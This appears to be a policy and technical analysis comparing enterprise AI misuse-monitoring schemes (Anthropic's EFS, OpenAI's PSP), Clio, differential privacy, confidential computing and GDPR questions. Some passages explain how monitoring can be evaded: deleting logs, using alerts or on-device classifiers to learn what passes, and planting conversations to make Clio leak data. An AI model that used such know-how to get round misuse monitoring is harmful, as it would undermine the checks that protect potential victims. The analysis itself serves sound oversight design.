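Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after many regulated companies objected to its 30-day storage rule. It worked on the design with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, and with companies such as Mastercard and Salesforce. Anthropic names no organisation representing employees or the customers' clients, although their conversations are also in the logs.

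The customer first chooses where to keep the data, for example in its own Amazon S3 or Google Cloud storage, and can encrypt it with its own keys. Anthropic's technical name for the stored data is Sealed Safety Data. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the text has reached the customer's storage.

Automated systems then scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so an analyst has to look up the conversations in the log to find out what happened.

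Anthropic accepts that human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. But many customers told it that their own people had to do the review, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. The flags therefore go directly to the customer, and EFS requires no human review by Anthropic. Customers must opt in separately to using their own storage, using their own encryption keys, and having fully automated review.

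Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. Anthropic also disables some features under EFS. Customers can't submit new jobs to its Batch API, which handles large jobs that can wait, and those who use their own keys can't get structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format) from the most capable models.

On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stay in its environment. A customer there has to trust Amazon or Google instead of Anthropic. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, by default keeps all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review what the classifiers flag, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS does not share the stored text with Anthropic.

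### Availability in December 2026

EFS was in public beta by 24 November, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). Europa Press's *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported the same day that its first customers were running it. Support for Microsoft's Foundry platform was still to come. Organisations also need Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that completing the application form does not guarantee access.

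AWS gives eligible Bedrock customers zero data retention (ZDR) until 31 December 2026, after which it will keep all of their traffic for up to 30 days. It plans to let them use their own storage and keys, but if a bank has not set these up by January, AWS could store the bank's conversations in its own logs.

It is harder to tell how widely customers use PSP, because OpenAI has not published how many have adopted it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays a Bloomberg report that the first testers included Microsoft and Databricks, a data company. OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September. By late November, its documentation described PSP as available and included a setup guide for it.

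| | ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Storage the customer controls | The customer's cloud account, if it selects that option |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it selects that option |
| What the software reads | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who runs the detection | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude |
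| What the customer receives | A full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity | No human review required; Anthropic did not describe a signal to its own staff when it announced EFS |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| How to appeal | To OpenAI, with as much text as the customer wants to share | No separate procedure in the announcement |
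| Status in early December 2026 | Documented; number of users unknown | Public beta for approved organisations |

### A stolen key in both systems

Suppose a thief copies an API key from a developer's laptop at a Lyon insurance company that uses the key to summarise claims. On Monday the thief sends two harmless questions to check that the key works. On Tuesday they ask about a known flaw in a type of office router, and on Wednesday they ask for a script that lists the accounts on a network. On Thursday they ask which security products detect remote-access software. By Friday they are using the model to sort files from a chain of dental clinics. The real-time classifiers allow these requests because a systems administrator could have sent almost any of them.

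With PSP, the requests are in the insurer's storage among thousands of claims summaries. The automated review might connect them on Thursday. If it does, OpenAI learns that the account shows suspected high-severity cyber misuse, but not whether the insurer is testing its own network or attacking someone else's. OpenAI can suspend the account, which stops both the thief and the insurer's claims work, or it can wait for the insurer to respond. The insurer's security team opens the log, finds requests that nobody there wrote, and cancels the key. If OpenAI has already suspended the account, the insurer can appeal and attach a few of the thief's requests without sending any customer's claim.

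With EFS, a Safety Case arrives in the insurer's storage and appears in its alert software. An analyst looks up the requests and cancels the key without Anthropic's involvement. This works well if the analyst is on duty, but if the case arrives on Thursday evening and nobody opens it until Monday, the thief can use the key for three more days. Anthropic could prevent this by automatically suspending a key when a severe case goes unanswered for a few hours, although some suspensions would interrupt legitimate work.

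The clinics would be better off if the provider had the text. Anthropic notified affected organisations when it investigated the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. Here, only the insurer can see which clinics the thief attacked, and it may hesitate to phone them because the call would reveal that the attack came through its own account.

An attacker with keys stolen from five companies can divide the work between them, leaving a fifth of the evidence in each company's storage. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither made clear in its announcement whether its software may compare text held by different customers. Comparing safety signals would reveal five similar alerts in the same week, but only if the signs at each company were strong enough to produce an alert.

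If the thief found the key by breaking into the customer's cloud, they might also be able to read the alerts or delete the log kept there. The insurer can reduce this risk by putting the log in a separate account and blocking changes or deletion until a set date.

### Automated reading is still processing

According to Willing, Anthropic promised that EFS would give customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That is too strong, because under ordinary ZDR the text normally disappears once the customer has received the response, whereas EFS needs a copy to exist until the window ends. Anthropic uses more careful wording in its technical documentation, where "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic.

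*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that a promise about what employees can see is not a promise about what the company's systems can see. Wherever the customer keeps the text, someone's software has to unlock and read it. Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". This partly answers the objection, because a tool the customer runs is less intrusive than one the provider runs. But in Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo's security chief says that "Anthropic operates the detection".

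The GDPR covers the scan in either case, and moving the text to the customer does not by itself make Anthropic or OpenAI a mere processor. The argument for treating the provider as a processor is better under EFS than under the older 30-day rule, because the customer stores the text, receives the flags and decides what to do about them. The argument is still incomplete, because the provider chooses what the software looks for and a customer that wants the strongest models has to accept some form of monitoring.

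The scan for stolen credentials should be easy to justify because the customer is protecting its own network, the kind of interest that Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises. A scan for biological weapons has less to do with the customer's security, unless the customer runs a laboratory. The customer could point to its interest in not having its staff or systems contribute to an attack, but it would need to set out that reasoning in its own assessment. The rules on sensitive data also apply. A hospital's stored prompts contain health data whether they are in Anthropic's account or the hospital's, although the hospital is far more likely to have a valid exception for storing them.

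The customer also has to justify how long it keeps the log. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* described the 30-day requirement as unchanged. The difference matters to a European customer because it cannot justify a storage period simply by saying that its supplier required it.

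New logs also create a litigation risk, because a court can order the insurer to hand over conversation records that would not exist under ordinary ZDR. It is less clear whether someone suing the AI company could get them, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in September that neither company had addressed the point. In American civil cases, parties must produce documents in their "possession, custody, or control". OpenAI could argue that it does not control the logs because it cannot open them, and the other side could reply that OpenAI's software opens them every day.

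Employees may not see the change as an improvement. Suppose the man in Ghent asks about the pesticide through his new employer's assistant and mentions his depression in the same conversation. If the software flags the conversation, someone in the employer's security department may read it. Many people would rather have it read by a stranger at an AI company than by a colleague who can tell their manager. A careful employer would limit the review to a few trained people and keep the log away from personnel staff. It would also tell employees about the monitoring in advance, which it should do under EU law anyway.

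### Checking a signal without seeing the text

OpenAI learns very little from a category and a severity level. "Cyber misuse, high severity" could describe an attack, an authorised security test or a teacher preparing an exercise. When a danger is rare, most flags are wrong, and a reviewer normally finds the mistakes by reading the conversation. OpenAI has given up that check for these customers, so it has to rely on the classifier or on the customer's explanation.

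OpenAI replies that customers can investigate using the information in their own systems and share what is relevant. This is probably enough when the customer is honest, and it may even produce better decisions. The insurer knows which developer owned the key and whether anyone had booked a security test, while OpenAI's reviewers would have to guess. But the customer selects the evidence, so a company that really had attacked somebody could send three harmless requests and leave out a fourth that showed the attack.

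A provider could make selective disclosure harder by keeping a digital fingerprint of each request, calculated with a secret key, and recording the order of the requests. If the customer later submitted an excerpt, the provider could check that it was genuine and see whether anything was missing from the middle. The provider would learn nothing about the content from the fingerprints alone. But it couldn't force the customer to reveal a missing request. The fingerprints would also count as personal data if they related to an identifiable person.

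The customer needs to be able to check the software too. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that by early September neither company had disclosed exactly what it treats as a cyberattack or as unsafe, and neither had published an independent audit. Without the criteria, a security firm can't tell why its work keeps raising alerts. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges of such architectures. Even if a customer has checked that one version sends out only a label, the next version could send more. An outside auditor would have to examine each significant update, or the customer would have to inspect everything that leaves its storage.

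An ordinary user who loses access usually has to take the matter up with the customer, because the customer has the conversation. This is sensible if the customer read the conversation before deciding to remove access. If the customer automatically locks out everyone named in an alert, the decision may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, and both the customer and the provider may have to explain their part in it. The customer can show the user what they wrote, but only the provider can explain why its software flagged it as dangerous.

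The customer also has to decide whether to call the police, because OpenAI's reviewers can't judge from a label whether a risk is imminent and credible. If an employee of the insurer described a plan to shoot colleagues, the insurer's staff would have to recognise the danger and phone the police. They know the people involved and can act quickly, but they have probably never made such a decision. Planned violence also isn't among the examples of misuse that Anthropic listed for EFS, so the system might not produce a Safety Case.

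### When the customer is the attacker

Both systems work best if the customer is the victim or has one bad employee. If the company itself is running fraud or attacking competitors, the alert goes to the people responsible. They learn that they have been detected, they can delete the log, and they have no reason to send the provider anything. In an EFS case, they might also use the alerts to work out which requests the software detects.

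OpenAI is in a better position here than Anthropic appears to be, because it receives its own signal and can close the account without the customer's cooperation. But Anthropic approves each organisation before letting it use EFS, which should exclude many anonymous fraudsters. It also keeps its real-time classifiers and enforcement running for customers with temporary ZDR, and it would be odd if they didn't also cover customers with EFS. Amazon can ask a Bedrock customer to explain suspicious use and suspend access if the customer doesn't answer.

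These powers stop the attacker from using the model, but they don't preserve evidence. If police ask what a suspected criminal company did with Claude last month, Anthropic may have nothing to give them, and the company may have deleted its records before police search its cloud account. A provider could require customers to use storage that nobody can erase for 30 days. It could also refuse further requests whenever the log stops reaching that storage. Both measures would leave the text with the customer and make it harder to destroy, but they would also prevent an honest company from quickly deleting something it had stored by mistake.

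OpenAI can also use Safety Retention once it suspects a customer of misuse, but it has promised to give the customer written notice first. A careful attacker who received the notice would stop or move to another provider. The notice protects innocent customers from secret surveillance, but it makes Safety Retention more useful for preventing further misuse than for finding out what has already happened.

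The risk seems acceptable when the customer is a bank that the provider has vetted and the main danger is that someone steals its key. It is harder to accept when a newly registered company with no known owners wants the strongest cyber model. It is therefore reasonable to restrict the systems to approved customers, even if this favours large firms with lawyers and a security department. Providers should publish the approval criteria so that a small medical practice can find out how to qualify.

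### Why consumers do not have these systems

Neither system covers personal accounts. OpenAI never offered ZDR on its consumer plans, and The Next Web cites an Axios report that PSP does not cover them. Anthropic already stored consumers' chats, so its 30-day rule changed nothing for them, but that does not explain why they should have less protection than a bank's employees.

The difference has practical causes. Most consumers have no cloud storage account and could not manage encryption keys safely. If they lost a key, they would lose their chat history. A provider also knows much less about somebody who has just signed up with an email address than about a bank.

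The larger obstacle is that both systems need someone other than the suspect to investigate. A company's security team can look into an employee or a stolen key, but on a personal account the customer and the suspect are usually the same person. If the man in Ghent were planning to poison his manager, sending him the Safety Case would only warn him. If he were innocent, he could explain himself, but the provider would have no independent person to check his explanation.

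A version of Private Retention would suit consumers better. The provider would encrypt the stored chats, let software read them and keep its staff out by default. A reviewer could see a short passage only after a second automated check had confirmed a severe flag. This would allow more human access than OpenAI promises under Private Retention, but much less than consumers have to accept now, and they would not have to manage any storage.

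## Aggregate analysis, confidential computing and on-device checks

Users have to trust a provider's promise that its staff will not read consumers' chats. Some designs also limit access, either by showing analysts only groups of conversations or by making the text unreadable to staff. How useful these designs are for monitoring misuse depends largely on whether they can still identify a single dangerous user.

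### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having employees read their chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A small model reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar summaries into clusters, and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, and another model removes clusters that still contain private information.

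The summary of the Ghent man's conversation might read "asks for help with a complaint to a former employer" and be grouped with hundreds of similar ones. An analyst would not see the manager's name or the depression, but might not see the pesticide question either. In a manual check of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones.

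The team also tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, and Clio assigned 94% to the right topic. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. The team thinks this is partly because Claude was reluctant to write harmful conversations, which made the test data worse. The team then ran an automated privacy auditor over 5,000 real conversations, which found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A run cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so money is not much of an obstacle.

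These results come from tests, and Clio has no mathematical privacy guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of the system that contained artificial medical chats. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make the cluster description reveal that person's illness. This worked for up to 65% of the targeted chats.

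Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun to share its results with outside researchers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, though they worked only from the clusters Anthropic had published. Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that this would be far too difficult to be worth the effort, because the attacker would not know which weeks a study covers and would have to get past random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that users' privacy then depends on that difficulty. Anthropic's position seems reasonable for a single study of 250,000 chats. It would be weaker if a provider published results every week, because attackers could then predict when to plant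 their conversations.

### Clio as an enforcement tool

Clio has helped Anthropic find abuse that can't be detected from any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but the pattern across them showed that the accounts were automated and being used to produce spam. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts that used one complicated prompt to get sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. In several of these cases, the wording varied enough to evade software that looks for matching text.

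For safety work, however, Anthropic switches off much of Clio's privacy protection. Tamkin and colleagues state that these runs don't apply the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check, and that authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. These staff can then open flagged conversations. The figures on private information are therefore weak evidence about this use. Clio still helps with data minimisation, because staff can start from cluster descriptions and open only the conversations that look suspicious.

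Anthropic has also used Clio to check its misuse classifiers, by comparing their results with a separate model's ratings of how worrying each cluster was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, ordinary security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A provider could probably do this with all the privacy protections on, because a recurring classifier mistake affects many users and so forms a large cluster.

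The Clio team acknowledges that the system is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse by a lone attacker.

### Why differential privacy hides a lone attacker

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect a published result. Software achieves this by adding random noise to the counts it publishes. An analysis M satisfies the definition if, for every possible outcome E:

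Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller value means more privacy. δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which is zero in the examples below.

A system might count conversations about making nerve agents and add noise with ε = 1. It would then report one or more about 27% of the time if the true count is zero, and about 73% of the time if the true count is one. The second probability is e (about 2.7) times the first, the largest ratio that differential privacy allows at this ε. An analyst who sees a count of one therefore cannot be confident that any such conversation took place.

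The limit also applies to alarms, because an alarm is an outcome. If a system raises a false alarm in 0.1% of runs without an attacker, its chance of detecting one attacker who writes one conversation is at most e^ε times 0.1%.

| ε | Largest allowed ratio (e^ε) | Highest possible detection rate with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 100% |

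A better classifier cannot remove this limit, because the limit follows from the privacy guarantee. Detection becomes reliable only at values of ε where the guarantee gives everybody else little protection. Groups are much easier to detect. If 50 accounts each ask the same forbidden question once, the noisy count at ε = 1 will be within five of the true count more than 99% of the time. Providers can therefore use differential privacy to find spam networks and new kinds of abuse, but not to find one person planning a biological attack.

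*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to chat summaries at Google. It groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method, adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations.

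The summaries lose a lot of detail under this protection. At the loosest setting tested, they covered 72% of the topics that a version of Clio without formal guarantees found. At the strictest setting, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The values of ε for the separate steps add up to at least 16 at the loosest setting and at least 4 at the strictest. An ε of 16 allows a ratio of almost nine million, so in practice users would rely more on the fixed keyword list than on the formal guarantee.

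Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately rather than to everything one person has written. Somebody who talks to a chatbot about their depression every evening for a month gets a guarantee about 30 times weaker, measured by ε, than somebody who does it once. Google has nevertheless used the method. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes it as a way to study what people ask image tools to do, and *SHIP* (2026) tests a newer differentially private method against Urania.

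### Running a classifier inside protected hardware

Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip, which encrypts the data in memory and blocks access by other software and the machine's administrators. This restricts who can read the text, but a classifier can still analyze individual conversations, so it can detect a lone attacker.

Remote attestation lets users check which code is running in the protected environment. When the environment starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of published versions. The device sends the prompt only if both checks pass, and encrypts it so that only this environment can decrypt it.

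A provider could put both the chatbot and a misuse classifier inside. The software would decrypt the prompt, answer it and score it. Information about the content would leave only if the score passed the threshold, and then only as a safety signal. With 20 categories and four levels of severity, there are 80 possible signals, so each carries just over six bits of information, far too little to reveal the Ghent man's letter. The published code would also have to limit the number of signals per conversation, since a version designed to leak the text could otherwise do so a few bits at a time.

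To detect misuse across sessions, the environment could encrypt each conversation, store it on ordinary servers and let the chip release the key only to approved code. If the environment destroyed the key after 30 days, nobody could read the stored copy. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also gives staff only a type and a severity, but customers don't yet have a published way to confirm which code produces these labels.

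Tetali also lists trust boundaries and operational tradeoffs as open problems for such designs, and software updates show why these are hard. A corrected classifier has a new fingerprint, so the chip will not release the keys to older conversations until somebody approves the new version. If the provider can approve updates alone, it can also approve one that reveals the text, and a government could order it to. If an outside body must agree, the fix for a classifier that is wrongly flagging thousands of people may be delayed. Engineers would also be unable to read the conversations it misclassified, so they would have to rely on artificial examples or on conversations that users send in.

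The hardware is not fully secure either. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected chips. Chip makers generally say they don't promise to prevent such physical attacks. This is a serious gap for misuse monitoring because the provider or its cloud company has physical access to the servers. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious employee or a hacker on the network, but less well against a provider determined to cheat.

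Speed is a smaller problem. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chip, Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed most typical language model requests by less than 7%. But the largest models run on many chips, and Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists secure connections between chips and efficient attestation among the remaining challenges. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that support is uneven and that Google's own AI chips did not yet have it. *OpenPcc* (2026) shows that an open system can work on commercially available hardware, although its prototype ran a model with only 8 billion parameters. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs also studied such designs in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

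*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggests enforcing misuse rules inside protected hardware instead of collecting users' chats. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version objected that this would make government surveillance of everyone "drastically easier", because private monitoring could easily become monitoring that isn't private. Publishing the code reduces that danger, since outsiders could see a new category being added to the rules, but it doesn't help if the law requires the new category or if nobody checks.

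### What Apple, Google and Meta monitor

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run services of this kind. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* stresses that Apple publishes every production build for inspection and that the user's device decides whether to trust a server. Meta uses protected hardware for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Google uses it for features on its Pixel phones.

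The three companies describe similar approaches to abuse in their technical descriptions. An anonymous token shows that a request comes from a genuine device or account without showing whose it is. The company can use these tokens to limit the number of requests, and the model can refuse harmful ones. But the servers don't keep the text after answering, and the company cannot link a user's requests from different days. It therefore cannot detect an attack spread over several days or ban someone for what they wrote.

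That risk is acceptable for a service that summarises family messages, but much harder to accept for a general chatbot that can help with malware or pathogens. We therefore can't infer from these services that such a chatbot doesn't need cross-session detection. A provider could add a classifier that connects requests inside the protected environment, but this would reduce users' anonymity.

According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, an outside audit by the security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them severe. A claim that a service uses protected hardware therefore doesn't show that the service is secure, because mistakes in the surrounding software can undo the protection.

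### Scanning on the user's device

A provider could instead run a small classifier on the user's phone. Recent phones are powerful enough for this. Google's scam detection on Pixel phones, for example, analyses calls on the device and warns the user if the caller sounds like a fraudster. The classifier would use the phone's battery and memory, and older phones may not be able to run it.

For an ordinary chatbot, an on-device check adds little privacy, because the prompt goes to the provider's servers anyway. It makes more sense when the model itself runs on the phone or when the provider has made the text on its servers unreadable. Even then, an attacker has the classifier on their own device and can test different wordings until one passes, without sending anything to the provider. They can also bypass the check by using a modified app or the API.

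Such scanning proved controversial in 2021, when Apple planned to compare photos on iPhones with known child abuse images before users uploaded them to its cloud. Apple staff would have seen an account's images only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software and produced harmless images that it wrongly matched with others. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

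*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and other prominent security researchers, argued that scanning on the device widens surveillance. Software on a phone can reach everything stored there, whereas a wiretap or a server scan reaches only what people send. Once the software is on every phone, governments can demand that it search for other material, and users cannot tell what it is searching for. The paper also warned that such scanning gives attackers a new target and that people can evade it or cause false matches.

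A provider could answer that it can already change its server classifiers at any time, and that a scanner limited to the chatbot's text box would read only what the user is about to send. This narrows the objection, but that limit is a software setting that an update or a court order could change. The objection is weaker when the scanner only warns the user, as Google's does. A warning might lead an angry person to reconsider, but it won't stop someone determined to poison people.

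European law draws a similar distinction. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent for access to information on a user's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. In its guidelines on that article, the EDPB accepts that an app can use information locally, but says the rule may apply once the information, or anything derived from it, leaves the device. A scan that only shows a warning on the screen could therefore be lawful without consent, but one that sends a safety signal off the device would probably need consent, which few attackers would give.

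### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. It already works for simple tasks. Apple uses it to let an iPhone look up an unknown caller in a database without revealing the caller's number to the server. A misuse check could work similarly. The phone would turn the prompt into a list of numbers and encrypt it, and the server would apply a linear classifier to the encrypted list. The provider would never see the prompt. The classifier's weights would stay on the server, hidden from attackers, which would solve one of the problems with on-device scanning.

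Only the phone can decrypt the score, however, so the provider would depend on the suspect's own device to report it. Secure multi-party computation, which splits the data between several servers so that none can read it alone, can deliver the score to the provider instead. The provider would also need proof that the prompt submitted for checking was the one the chatbot answered. Running the chatbot itself on the protected data would solve this, but it is very slow. *PUMA* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports taking about five minutes per token with a model of 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 300-token answer takes about 25 hours. Even a system a hundred times faster would need 15 minutes with a model of that size, and today's leading models are far larger.

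### When an output is no longer personal data

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so it matters to a provider whether a cluster description or a safety signal still counts as personal data. The main ruling is the Court of Justice of the EU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025), which concerned coded comments that an EU agency passed to a consulting firm. The Court found that such data are not always personal for every recipient. It also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it, without any further analysis of its content or effects. The same should apply to the opinions people express to a chatbot about their managers or politics.

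The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, set out a practical test for whether data are anonymous. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The chance of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero. Data are safely anonymous if they contain no record unique to one person, nobody can link them to other information about a person, and they do not support a specific and meaningful inference about anyone.

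For the last criterion, the EDPB suggests comparing the result with and without one person's data. If an inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about the population, not from that person's data. Differential privacy makes nearly the same comparison, so a small ε would be strong evidence of anonymity if it covers everything the person wrote and not just one conversation.

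| Output | Is it personal data for the provider? |
|---|---|
| Clio's published clusters | Probably not, if nobody can realistically single out a user |
| Clio's safety results, linked to accounts | Yes |
| Statistics with a small ε for each user | Very probably not |
| A safety signal about a consumer's account | Yes, because the provider can ban that user |
| A safety signal about a company's account | Often yes, because the company may be able to identify the employee |
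| Text that only protected hardware can decrypt | The provider should assume so |

The signal about a company's account is the least obvious case, because OpenAI may not know which employee wrote the prompt. But under the draft, data also become personal for a business that is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can identify the person. A provider more or less does this when it discusses an alert with its customer.

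A provider also can't avoid the GDPR by using protected hardware. The EDPB points out that encryption is reversible by design and differs from anonymisation. A provider that decides what the classifier looks for remains a controller even if it cannot read the text.

Turning chats into anonymous statistics is processing of personal data, so it needs a legal basis and, if the chats contain health data, an exception under Article 9. According to the draft, controllers can normally presume that the legal basis and exception for the original processing still apply if the anonymisation belongs to the same activity and serves the same purposes. This presumption helps a provider that turns flagged chats into statistics on misuse, but not one that uses them to study the labour market. It also cannot supply an Article 9 exception that the original scan lacked. Anonymising chats immediately and then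 deleting the originals counts in the provider's favour in the legitimate interests test.

### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design. A controller must build the data protection principles into its systems, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. In doing so, it can consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risks to people. By default, it may process only the data that each purpose needs. This limit applies to how much data it collects, how long it stores the data and who can access them.

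The article does not name any technology, so a regulator could not demand homomorphic encryption for a chatbot if it meant each answer took a day. Cheaper measures are harder to refuse. For example, a provider whose staff read raw chats to study general usage would struggle to explain why it doesn't use a tool like Clio, which costs a twentieth of a cent per conversation. The article's default limit on access also supports showing reviewers the flagged passage before the rest of the conversation.

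It is less clear whether Article 25 requires confidential computing. A provider can reasonably say that the hardware is not ready for its largest models. That argument is weaker for the abuse-monitoring log, because a much smaller model can search stored conversations for patterns of misuse and could run on protected hardware that cloud companies already sell. A large provider that keeps millions of unflagged chats for 30 days should at least have to document why it does not use such hardware for this search. Article 25 applies only to controllers, so a provider that claims to monitor business customers' chats as their processor could argue that the customer must make this assessment. But the customer usually cannot redesign the provider's log.
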